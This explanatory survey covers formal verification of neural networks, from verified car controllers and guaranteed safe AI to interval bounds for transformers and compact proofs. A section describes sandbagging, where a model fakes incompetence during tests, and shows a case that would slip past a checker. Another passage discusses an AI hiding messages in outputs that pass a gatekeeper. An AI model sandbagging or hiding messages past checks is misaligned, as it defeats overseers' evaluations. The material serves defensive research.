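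Computer arithmetic is harder to handle. Vehicle assumes exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that results ignoring rounding are irrelevant to real models. That seems too strong for a three-layer controller running at 32 bits, whose rounding errors would normally be tiny compared with 1.25 metres. The solver could prove a limit of 1.2 metres to leave room for these errors, but a complete proof would still have to show that they stay within the 0.05-metre margin.

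### How large the network can be

By 2025, the largest network verified entirely in a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. Specialised solvers had handled networks with up to millions of neurons, partly by computing ranges of values layer by layer. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, makes the more cautious claim that the solvers can verify linear specifications of small to medium-sized networks. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion weights, far beyond what these tools can verify.

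### Components without a formula for their task

Faster solvers would not be enough for a language model, because the solver would also need the specification as a formula. In the example of the clinic's message moving an appointment from 3 May to 5 May, Lemma 1 is easy to state. It says that the program books the right day if the model's summary contains the new date. To prove Lemma 3, however, a solver would need a formula that picks out the new date in any message a person might write, and anyone who had such a formula could run it instead of the model.

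A weaker condition, such as requiring the summary's date to occur somewhere in the message, would also accept 3 May. Nobody knows how to write the strong condition, unlike in the Dafny cases where the postcondition was weak. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle doesn't easily apply to language or computer vision.

In a system that uses vision, one component can be hard to specify even when the rest has a clear specification. If the car had a camera instead of a position sensor, "stays on the road" would mean the same thing, and so would the requirement that readings be within 0.25 metres of the true position. But proving that a vision network meets this requirement takes a mathematical description of the images a camera can produce at each position, in any weather.

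### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for much more powerful systems. Its scheme has three components, and the car example contains a small version of each. The last column summarises one of the paper's own examples, an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

| Component | What it supplies | The car | DNA screening |
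|---|---|---|---|
| World model | the possible effects of an output | the equations, with limits on wind and sensor error | how molecular structure relates to disease |
| Safety specification | which effects are acceptable | \|p\| ≤ 3 | no sequences usable for pathogens or toxins |
| Verifier | a guarantee relative to the world model | Agda, Vehicle and Marabou | a bound on the risk of each sequence |

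The proposal is more general than Vehicle in several ways. The world model may be probabilistic, and people may build it with the help of machine learning. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never occurs. The verifier may also check each output as it arrives, which avoids any proof about the weights. For the car, such a *gatekeeper* takes two lines:

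```
let c = controller(x, y) in
if |c + 2*x - y| < 1.25 then c else y - 2*x
```

Both branches satisfy Φ, so Lemma 1 applies whatever the network does, even if it is untrained. This works because Φ can be tested on a single output and a safe fallback is known.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss unclear specifications at length. Suppose a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the system believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. One option on their scale of specifications is a logical formula in which trained networks define the human concepts. Those networks would be part of the trusted base, like the model that judges dialogues inside a type.

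They also note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe under that model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%, so a guarantee over a long period needs an extremely reliable model.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He notes that engineers formally verified the Perseverance lander's onboard software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing, despite the money and effort spent on their safety. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that the whole scheme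 moves the difficulty into the world model, and someone still has to show that the model fits reality.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need not be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. The car's model is one, since it doesn't forecast the wind and only limits how fast the wind can change. The reply is convincing for a car, because people can measure gusts and sensor errors but can't read a controller's weights. However, the limits have to be true, since a single gust that changes the wind speed by 1.5 could push the car to 1.25 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.5 metres.

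Ammann therefore recommends a monitor that compares the model with incoming data while the system runs, and a cautious backup system that takes over if they disagree. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. In the car example, monitoring is useful even with a proof, because the proof relies on assumptions about the wind and the sensor, and monitoring can reveal when they fail. By the same steps as before, the next reading should differ from c + 2r₁ − r₀ by at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 metres if the assumptions hold. A larger difference means that at least one has failed, but they can also fail without causing such a difference, and the warning may come after the car has left the road.

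The two sides disagree more about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes testing only whether any of the virus's proteins can open a way into a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it doesn't cover a danger Dickson mentions, that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann considers the full screening system too hard for current technology.

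Another objection is that a clever AI could hide messages or harmful side effects in outputs that pass the check. The car's gatekeeper, for example, lets the network choose any value in an interval 2.5 wide. Ammann would require a proof that the approved solution is the only one, so the AI can only give it or withhold it. Few practical tasks have a single acceptable solution, but a weaker version of this requirement limits how much choice the AI has.

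Dickson does not expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, and Ammann agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots because language is too open a domain. Ammann sees better prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with well-understood science.

### The proposal in 2026

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan included developing specialised AI systems, but ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had dropped this part. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations over the preceding year, so he now expected them to gain many of the necessary skills without the programme's help.

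By May 2026, Ammann had become the programme's director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from machine learning to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. The programme had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely and prioritises making society more resilient.

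The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is ordinary code with a precise task, so it avoids the problems of opaque weights and missing specifications. Ink & Switch, a research lab that hosts the programme's notebook, says supply chains are a planned testbed. Supply chains are closer to the original aim of controlling physical systems with AI.

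For neural controllers, Ammann's plan relies on *neural certificates*, which are additional trained functions. For example, one might assign each state of a power grid a number that must fall at every step until the grid is stable. Finding such a function takes a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less, and the check doesn't rely on the training being sound.

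## Computing output ranges from a network's weights

An exact solver, like the one that checks Vehicle's steering network, may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Interval analysis* is much faster. It goes through the weights once and computes a range that contains every output the network can give for a given range of inputs. Samuel Gélineau, a software engineer who has published work on type systems, thought of applying it to weights on his own and later learned that this was a standard technique. His post *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026) demonstrates a proof that a small network makes no mistakes on a chosen set of inputs, and an attempt to prove that a network isn't hiding an ability during tests.

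### Layers and shapes

A type checker can use some of a network's structure. A network is a graph of layers that pass *tensors* to one another, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. *TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library that makes a tensor's shape part of its type. The example below comes from that paper.

```
def model :=
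  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 8,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 8 1
  ]
```

A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

| Layer | Type | Numbers set by training |
|---|---|---|
| `linear 2 8` | [2] → [8] | 16 weights, 8 constants |
| `relu` | [8] → [8] | none |
| `linear 8 1` | [8] → [1] | 8 weights, 1 constant |
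| whole network | [2] → [1] | 33 |

Shape types compose like function types. If one layer turns 2 numbers into 8 and the next turns 8 into 1, together they turn 2 into 1, and Lean can check this from the layers' shapes alone. It would reject the network if the last layer were `linear 7 1`. This check is useful because shape errors are among the most common bugs in deep learning, according to research that George and colleagues cite.

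But the type [2] → [1] doesn't depend on any of the 33 numbers. In TorchLean's example, the network has the same type before and after 200 steps of training, and it would have that type even if every weight were zero. Shape types therefore can't distinguish a network that behaves well from one that doesn't. They can even miss structural mistakes, such as an attention mask that has the right shape but hides the wrong words.

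### From input ranges to output ranges

To find out how a network behaves, a checker has to use the weights themselves. Urban, in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, writes out a small network as an ordinary program with its weights as constants. With shorter names and without an output that the final decision doesn't use, it looks like this:

```
h1 = relu(-0.31*a + 0.99*b - 0.63)
h2 = relu(-1.25*a - 0.64*b + 1.88)
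k1 = relu( 0.40*h1 + 1.21*h2)
k2 = relu( 0.64*h1 + 0.69*h2 - 0.39)
y  = 1.42*k1 + 0.40*k2 - 0.45
```

The network gives one answer if y is below 30 and another otherwise. This program has a syntax tree, but nobody has specified what `h1` or `k2` should mean.

Interval analysis runs the program on ranges instead of numbers. For the largest value of a sum, it takes the top of each range that has a positive weight and the bottom of each range that has a negative one. For the smallest value, it does the opposite. Suppose a and b are both between 0 and 1:

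| | Smallest value | Largest value | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −0.31 − 0.63 = −0.94 | 0.99 − 0.63 = 0.36 | 0 to 0.36 |
| h2 | −1.25 − 0.64 + 1.88 = −0.01 | 1.88 | 0 to 1.88 |
| k1 | 0 | 0.40 × 0.36 + 1.21 × 1.88 = 2.42 | 0 to 2.42 |
| k2 | −0.39 | 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.69 × 1.88 − 0.39 = 1.14 | 0 to 1.14 |
| y | −0.45 | 1.42 × 2.42 + 0.40 × 1.14 − 0.45 = 3.44 | no ReLU |

Since y never exceeds 3.44, the network gives the same answer for every a and b in the range. The analysis multiplies each weight twice, once for each end of a range, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of weights.

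The range of a layer works like a postcondition, because the calculation for `k1` uses nothing about `h1` and `h2` except their ranges. George and colleagues explain why this is sound for any network. If the rule for each operation gives a range that contains the true result, then by induction over the graph, the range for the final output contains its true value. Unlike a type, a range depends on the inputs. If `a` could be as large as 2, the checker would have to compute every range again.

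George and colleagues also address part of the rounding problem that affects Vehicle. They define 32-bit arithmetic in Lean and prove that the intervals their operations produce in this format contain the exact results. The proofs don't cover the separate code that runs networks on graphics processors.

### Lost connections between neurons

The true range of y in Urban's network is about −0.43 to 3.14, slightly narrower than the computed one. `h1` reaches 0.36 only when b is 1, and `h2` reaches 1.88 only when b is 0. The analysis combines both maxima anyway, because it tracks the range of each value but not how the two values are related.

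The effect can be much larger. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. Each neuron has the range 0 to 1, so the analysis gives 0 − 1 = −1 as the smallest output and 1 − 0 = 1 as the largest. Checking whether the output stays below 0.5 would then produce a false alarm.

Splitting the input range narrows the computed output range. Computing separately for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1 shrinks it to −0.5 to 0.5. But halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

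CROWN keeps some of the connections by giving each neuron an upper and a lower bound that are linear formulas in the inputs, instead of two numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the difference is x − x = 0. When x can be negative, the bounds are no longer exact. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1, so the result is no better than with plain intervals. With α = 1/2, it is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α.

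George and colleagues compared these methods on 30 verification problems for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Plain intervals proved none, and CROWN in Lean proved 6. An external α-CROWN program reported 13, but these count as proved in TorchLean only once Lean has checked the bounds that the program exports.

### Parity Bot

Gélineau's first demonstration, Parity Bot, builds on TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a tiny network. He chose a task slightly too hard for the network, so a few mistakes always remain after training. The page shows the inputs as a grid with the mistakes in red, and the mistakes land in different places each time a visitor trains the network. The safety property is that the top row contains no mistakes.

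The checker takes a range of inputs that includes the whole top row and computes the range of outputs. If the output range contains only correct answers, the top row has no mistakes. The checker doesn't find the mistakes elsewhere in the grid, which Gélineau says would take exponential time. He points out that mistakes are so rare that tests on a few inputs would suggest the network is always right.

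The page already shows where the mistakes are, so at this size one could run the network on every input in the row. Interval analysis becomes useful when there are too many inputs to try. For example, 40 on/off inputs have about a trillion combinations, but the analysis still needs only one pass.

Gélineau admits the property is contrived. He regards it as a first step towards proving more interesting ones, such as that a network moving through a simple game world is trying neither to collect nor to avoid coins.

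### Sandbagging

A model is *sandbagging* if it pretends to be incompetent during tests and uses its full ability once deployed. Gélineau (gelisam) built a checker for this in January 2026 at a weekend competition on AI manipulation. He reports that 24 of the 65 projects tried to measure whether a model is deceptive, and that his was the only one guaranteed never to pass an unsafe model.

The ability in question is addition. Each row of the grid is a context (a test or a deployment) and each column is an addition problem, so the correct answer is the same in every row. Gélineau reasons that a sandbagging model will make no mistakes in at least one context, the one where it stops hiding its ability. He therefore calls a model honest if it makes at least one mistake in every context.

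That condition is hard to check with ranges, so he uses a stricter one, that the model gets the same sum wrong in every context. The checker takes a range that covers all contexts for one sum and tests whether the output range excludes the correct answer. The invented models below show how the conditions differ:

| Model | Wrong in test 1 | Wrong in test 2 | Wrong in deployment | Honest by Gélineau's definition | Can the checker accept it? |
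|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 3, 4 + 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 + 3 | 4 + 4 | 1 + 6 | yes | no, a false alarm |
| C | 2 + 3, 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 | none | no | no |

The guarantee that the checker never passes an unsafe model depends on this definition of honesty. Suppose a model deliberately fails 500 of 1,000 sums in every test but only one in deployment, and that one is also among its failures in every test. The model hides its ability to do 499 sums in each test, yet it counts as honest and the checker can accept it. A useful version would need to compare how often the model fails in different contexts, which one column can't show.

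### Training a network that the checker accepts

When a compiler raises a false alarm, the programmer rewrites the code. Gélineau planned to do something similar by training networks until the checker accepted one, but his first version never accepted any. Ordinary training only reduces mistakes, so once the top row is correct, it does nothing to make the row easier to verify.

Suppose the next layer multiplies one of the two identical neurons by w and the other by −w, then adds the results. The output is zero for every w, but the computed range runs from −w to w. If the checker requires outputs between −0.5 and 0.5, it rejects w = 1 and accepts w = 0.4. Both networks produce the same outputs, so a loss based on those outputs can't favour the one that passes.

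Adding a fixed penalty for rejection wouldn't help either, because the verdict, like the true-or-false condition in Gavranović's example, gives training no signal. Gélineau instead changed *backpropagation*, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight. His version computes a loss for each end of the output range, based on how far that end is from where it should be. It adjusts the last layer's weights to reduce the average of the two losses, then calculates which input ranges would have helped that layer and repeats the process one layer back. In the example, this would steadily lower w until the range fits.

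A setting called "importance of theoretical safety" determines how strongly training favours a good range over correct outputs. A high value should make the network easier to verify but cause more mistakes. Gélineau gives no figures for the extra mistakes.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses the term *property-driven training* for methods that train a network directly on a specification, as Vehicle does. In *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) measured the drawbacks it can have. Their network predicts which faces of a die are showing, under the constraint that it never predicts two opposite faces together. The table's last three columns give the share of test inputs for which a verifier proved that the constraint holds for every nearby input. A distance of 16/255 lets each pixel change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps.

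| Training | Prediction accuracy | Verified at 4/255 | Verified at 8/255 | Verified at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 85.8% | 20.6% | 0% | 0% |
| with an older constraint loss, DL2 | 82.6% | 51.5% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| with Flinkow and Monahan's loss | 78.9% | 100% | 100% | 91.2% |

(The slides label the accuracy column only "PAcc", presumably for prediction accuracy.)

Flinkow and Monahan's loss addresses the same weakness that Gélineau found. If the constraint is that an output f is at most 5, DL2's loss is max(0, f − 5). Like Vehicle's loss for the car, it is zero once the constraint holds, so training stops pushing the output down. Flinkow and Monahan use log(1 + e^(f − 5)), which is about 0.31 at f = 4 and still falls as f falls. They search for the nearby input that comes closest to violating the constraint, or violates it most, and train on that input, whereas Gélineau trains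 on ranges.

The network gains 91 percentage points in verified inputs at the largest distance and loses 7 points in accuracy. That is a good trade if the constraint matters, but the constraint is weak, since a network that gave the same possible answer for every image would satisfy it perfectly. The figures are also preliminary. Two months earlier, *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) reported similar results for the new loss, with 77.5% accuracy and 92.7% verified at 16/255, but its figure for DL2 at 4/255 was 83.8%, compared with 51.5% in the later results.

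Flinkow also presents a controller for a gliding drone, where the constraint is that the drone pitches up when it is close above its path and descending fast. With DL2, the share of test cases that met this constraint rose from 0% to 100%, but the controller's error more than tripled.

A system may be unsafe even when a constraint on its network has been proved. Flinkow cites a 2022 study of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each of which had to give the right advice in situations such as an intruder approaching from the left. The networks passed these checks in isolation, but the system was unsafe when each piece of advice affected the next situation. It lacked a proof like Vehicle's Lemma 1, which connects the network's property to the safety of the whole system.

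### Why attention produces wide ranges

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain a kind of layer that the networks above don't have. In an *attention* layer, each token collects information from other tokens. The layer computes a *query* for the token doing the collecting, and a *key* and a *value* for each token it can collect from. Multiplying the query by key j, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score sⱼ. An operation called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

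aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ of the values.

Suppose there are two tokens, both values are exactly 10, and both scores can be anywhere from about −1.1 to 1.1. Each attention weight is then between 0.1 and 0.9. The output is always 10, because a weighted average of 10 and 10 is 10. Interval analysis gives

The smallest output is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the largest is 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 18.

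It treats the weights as independent, so it includes the case where both are 0.9, although they must add up to 1. Longer texts make this worse. With 100 tokens and the same range of scores, each weight is between about 0.001 and 0.083, and the computed output runs from about 1 to 83.

The attention scores also get ranges that are too wide. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but a score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. They can come from the same token. If both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, their product x² is between 0 and 1, but the interval rule gives −1 to 1. The next layer starts from these wide ranges and widens them further. Gélineau found that the results were "uselessly wide".

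### Tighter bounds for transformers

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, remove the error in the weighted average. They take a range for each score and compute the exact smallest and largest output that those ranges allow. The smallest output always occurs when every score is at one end of its range. More precisely, the scores of the tokens with the smallest values are at the top, and the rest are at the bottom. So after sorting the tokens by value, one has to try only n + 1 cases instead of 2ⁿ. For the two-token example:

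| Values | Plain intervals | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2 to 18 | exactly 10 |
| 10 and 20 | 3 to 27 | 11 to 19 |

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on small attention models for images. One model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each picture into 16 patches. Under pixel changes of up to 0.03, CROWN verified 20.3% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly, and the new method verified 77.8%. For a model that recognises all ten digits, the figures were 0.1% and 1.2%. They also prove that no method can do better if it receives only a separate range for each score. Any further gain has to come from information about how the scores relate to each other or to the values.

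*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on the products inside the attention scores. If a query entry q and a key entry k are both between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the same one of these bounds. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so k is a much tighter bound than q. Using the smaller of the two every time would be better, but the minimum isn't a linear formula, so CROWN-style methods can't pass it on directly. Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum as q − ReLU(q − k) and apply existing linear bounds for ReLU. They tested this on 1,400 tasks with ten text classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, and report tighter results on most of the tasks.

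None of these methods establishes how far its bound is from the truth, so a failed check could mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, estimates this gap for a single *attention head*, one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. The method handles the scores and values together instead of one operation at a time. Its error shrinks with the square of the input range, so halving a small range cuts the error to about a quarter. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

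Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, whereas Ataei attributes it to the products of queries and keys. Ataei's case is stronger. He proves that when the query is fixed, an efficient method can find the exact worst case for common kinds of input range. When the query varies too, the problem is *NP-hard* even for two tokens, so probably no efficient method solves every case exactly. Vertex-Softmax is consistent with his explanation, since it solves the softmax step exactly and quickly once it has the score ranges.

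Ataei also shows that bounding each operation separately can make the output bounds too loose, because the method adds up the worst cases of all operations even if no single input causes them together. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x and 1 − x can each reach 1, so adding their separate maximums gives a bound of 2, although their sum is always 1. Ataei proves that CROWN and similar methods have this looseness on the curved parts of a transformer's computation, even with the best choice of slopes.

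These methods are still far from covering a modern language model. The complete transformers in these studies are small image models and text classifiers such as TinyBERT. Ataei studies a larger model, GPT-2 small, but bounds the output of each attention head separately, for changes to the numbers that head receives, and does not bound the text the model produces. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* adds that the usual benchmarks for verifiers cover a narrow class of problems, far from what industry needs.

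It is also unclear what input range would be useful for text. A small change to a picture gives another picture, but as Flinkow notes, the points close to a sentence's numerical representation don't correspond to meaningful sentences. A proof about every point in the range can still cover a few real substitutions, such as synonyms whose representations lie within it. Ataei's method can instead find the exact worst case over a list of permitted word substitutions, again for one attention head. Gélineau's *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers* proposes avoiding ranges over attention altogether by training a model to translate weights into code that is easier to analyse.

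## Recovering a checkable program from a transformer

Interval analysis uses a network's weights but no knowledge of how the network gets its answers. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to supply that knowledge by working backwards from the weights to an algorithm that a person can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used it to shorten proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

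### The largest of four numbers

The main experiment used 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points. Each has a single attention head and no separate layers of neurons. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of inputs.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The naive proof consists of running the model on every one and counting the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and four numbers was the most that Gross and colleagues could check this way.

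They then studied the weights and found a simple algorithm. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number's attention score hardly depends on its position, and it rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by one. After softmax, each increase of one therefore multiplies the attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. For the input 12, 45, 7, 50, the number 50 gets about 480 times as much attention as 45, so the output is almost purely a copy of 50.

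To use such knowledge in a proof, they write a program that computes a number from a model's weights, and they prove that for any weights this number is at most the model's true accuracy. Running the program on one model then gives a proven lower bound on that model's accuracy. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

### Checking fewer inputs

Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 25, and we want to know whether the model prefers 40 to some wrong answer. If we ignore the small effect of position, it does so exactly when a sum of four terms is positive, with one term g for each number. (The terms also depend on the last number and on the wrong answer, which stay the same here.) Compare this input with two others, in which 12 or 7 appears twice:

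| Input | Sum that must be positive |
|---|---|
| 12, 40, 12, 25 | 2g(12) + g(40) + g(25) |
| 7, 40, 7, 25 | 2g(7) + g(40) + g(25) |
| 12, 40, 7, 25 | g(12) + g(7) + g(40) + g(25) |

The third sum is the average of the first two, so if the model is right on the first two inputs, it must be right on the third. The proof can therefore skip every input with four different numbers, which reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. To account for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order.

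Bounding parts of the calculation separately gives even shorter proofs that don't go through 64³ cases. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this idea, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies. The table gives the average over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
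| separate bounds, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| separate bounds, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The separate bounds are much weaker because they combine worst cases that can't occur together, as interval analysis does.

Averaging recovers part of the loss. Suppose the model's lead for the right answer is f + g, and both depend on a number y, while g also varies slightly with something else:

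| | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| y = 2 | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |

The smallest f is 0 and the smallest g is −1, so bounding them separately shows only that the lead is at least −1, which doesn't prove it is positive. If we first move the average of g for each y from g to f, f becomes 10 in both rows and g stays between −1 and 1. The lead is then at least 9, the true minimum. This works only because someone knew that g depends mainly on y.

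Unlike Vehicle's proof about the car, a proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves open which inputs the model gets wrong. If a user or an attacker chose mostly those inputs, the model could fail far more than 4.7% of the time.

### Small errors with no known pattern

The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64 × 64 table, which is a product of four matrices. Nearly all of the table follows one pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so Gross and colleagues can replace the table with the pattern and bound the small remainder.

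Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them would take less computation. But each simplification leaves a remainder, and the proof has to assume that the remainders reinforce one another as strongly as possible. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Random-looking errors usually largely cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short argument for why particular ones do. They suggest that future work might have to settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

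The remainders also affect how tight a bound is at a given proof length. Proofs that rely on the single pattern gave tighter bounds for models that followed it more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network, wherever it came from.

### Compact proofs since then

Two more papers from 2024 applied the method to other small networks. One of them, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studies networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a few objects. It proposes a new explanation of these networks and supports it with shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations allowed.

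*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with *MLP layers*, the layers of ordinary neurons between a transformer's attention layers. The models of Gross and colleagues have no such layers. In a network that adds numbers on a clock face, an MLP layer approximately computes an integral. The paper's goal is proofs whose computation grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product. For 100,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that is roughly 110,000 operations instead of a billion.

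A person had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe based on a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal state at many layers using one shared list of *features*. Only a few features are active for any one input. Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between the model's real state after layer l and the state rebuilt from the features. Then

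εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ bounds the new error at that layer. If K is 2 and t is 0.01 for each of ten layers, the bound reaches 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, over a thousand times the error of a single layer.

Part of t comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% and hardly affected how well the features rebuilt the model's state. The method has become more automatic since 2024, and its bounds are informative for single MLP layers, but its bounds for a full language model still guarantee nothing.

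### Transformers and RASP programs

Instead of using an explanation to shorten a proof about the weights, one could replace the weights with code and check the code. RASP, a programming language that dates from 2021, makes this plausible because its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | decides how much each position attends to each other position | attention scores |
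| aggregate | averages values over the selected positions | attention output |
| element-wise operation | computes something at each position separately | MLP layer |

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that another group trained transformers in the same year whose weights were restricted to values that correspond to a valid RASP program. Each of these networks agrees with its program by construction. The method does not work for ordinary transformers, which are trained without this restriction.

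Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small transformers with ordinary training. One of these finds the most frequent letter in a text. In simplified notation, they recovered this program from it:

```
share  = aggregate(all positions, letter)
score  = project(share)
answer = softmax(score)
```

For the text `abaca`, the first line gives a share of 0.6 for `a` and 0.2 each for `b` and `c`. The second line turns these shares into scores, so `a` gets the highest score.

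The method has two stages. The first translates the transformer into a program with exactly the same outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that this is possible for any transformer built like GPT-2 if a linear operation can replace the step that rescales values between layers. The program must represent every path through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For the letter task, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines and a four-layer one became 16,201,616 lines.

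The second stage removes whatever has little influence on the output and replaces learned tables with standard operations where possible. Both programs shrank to three lines. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs.

Success depended on whether a network could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150.

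| Kind of task | Handles longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms, such as sorting | yes | 8 | 8 |
| algorithms, such as sorting | no | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages, such as balanced brackets | yes | 14 | 9 |
| formal languages, such as balanced brackets | no | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that some ordinary transformers learn short programs, though all of these are tiny and perform a single task.

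### From the code back to the network

To apply a proof about recovered code to the original network, we also need to know how closely the two agree. Let N be the network and P the recovered program, and suppose a checker proves that P(x) ≤ 5 for every input x. If N(x) and P(x) never differ by more than δ, then N(x) ≤ 5 + δ. Now suppose the network and program each score several answers and pick the one with the highest score. If no score differs by more than δ between the two, and the program's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 2δ, the network picks the same answer.

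Agreement on 90% of random inputs doesn't provide such a δ. Even if a checker proved the three-line program correct on every text, the network could be wrong on about a tenth of the texts, and more often on texts unlike those in the test. Only the first stage of the decompilation has a proof of equivalence, and the program that stage produces can be millions of lines long. The proof also requires the linear replacement to be exact, but in practice it is approximate.

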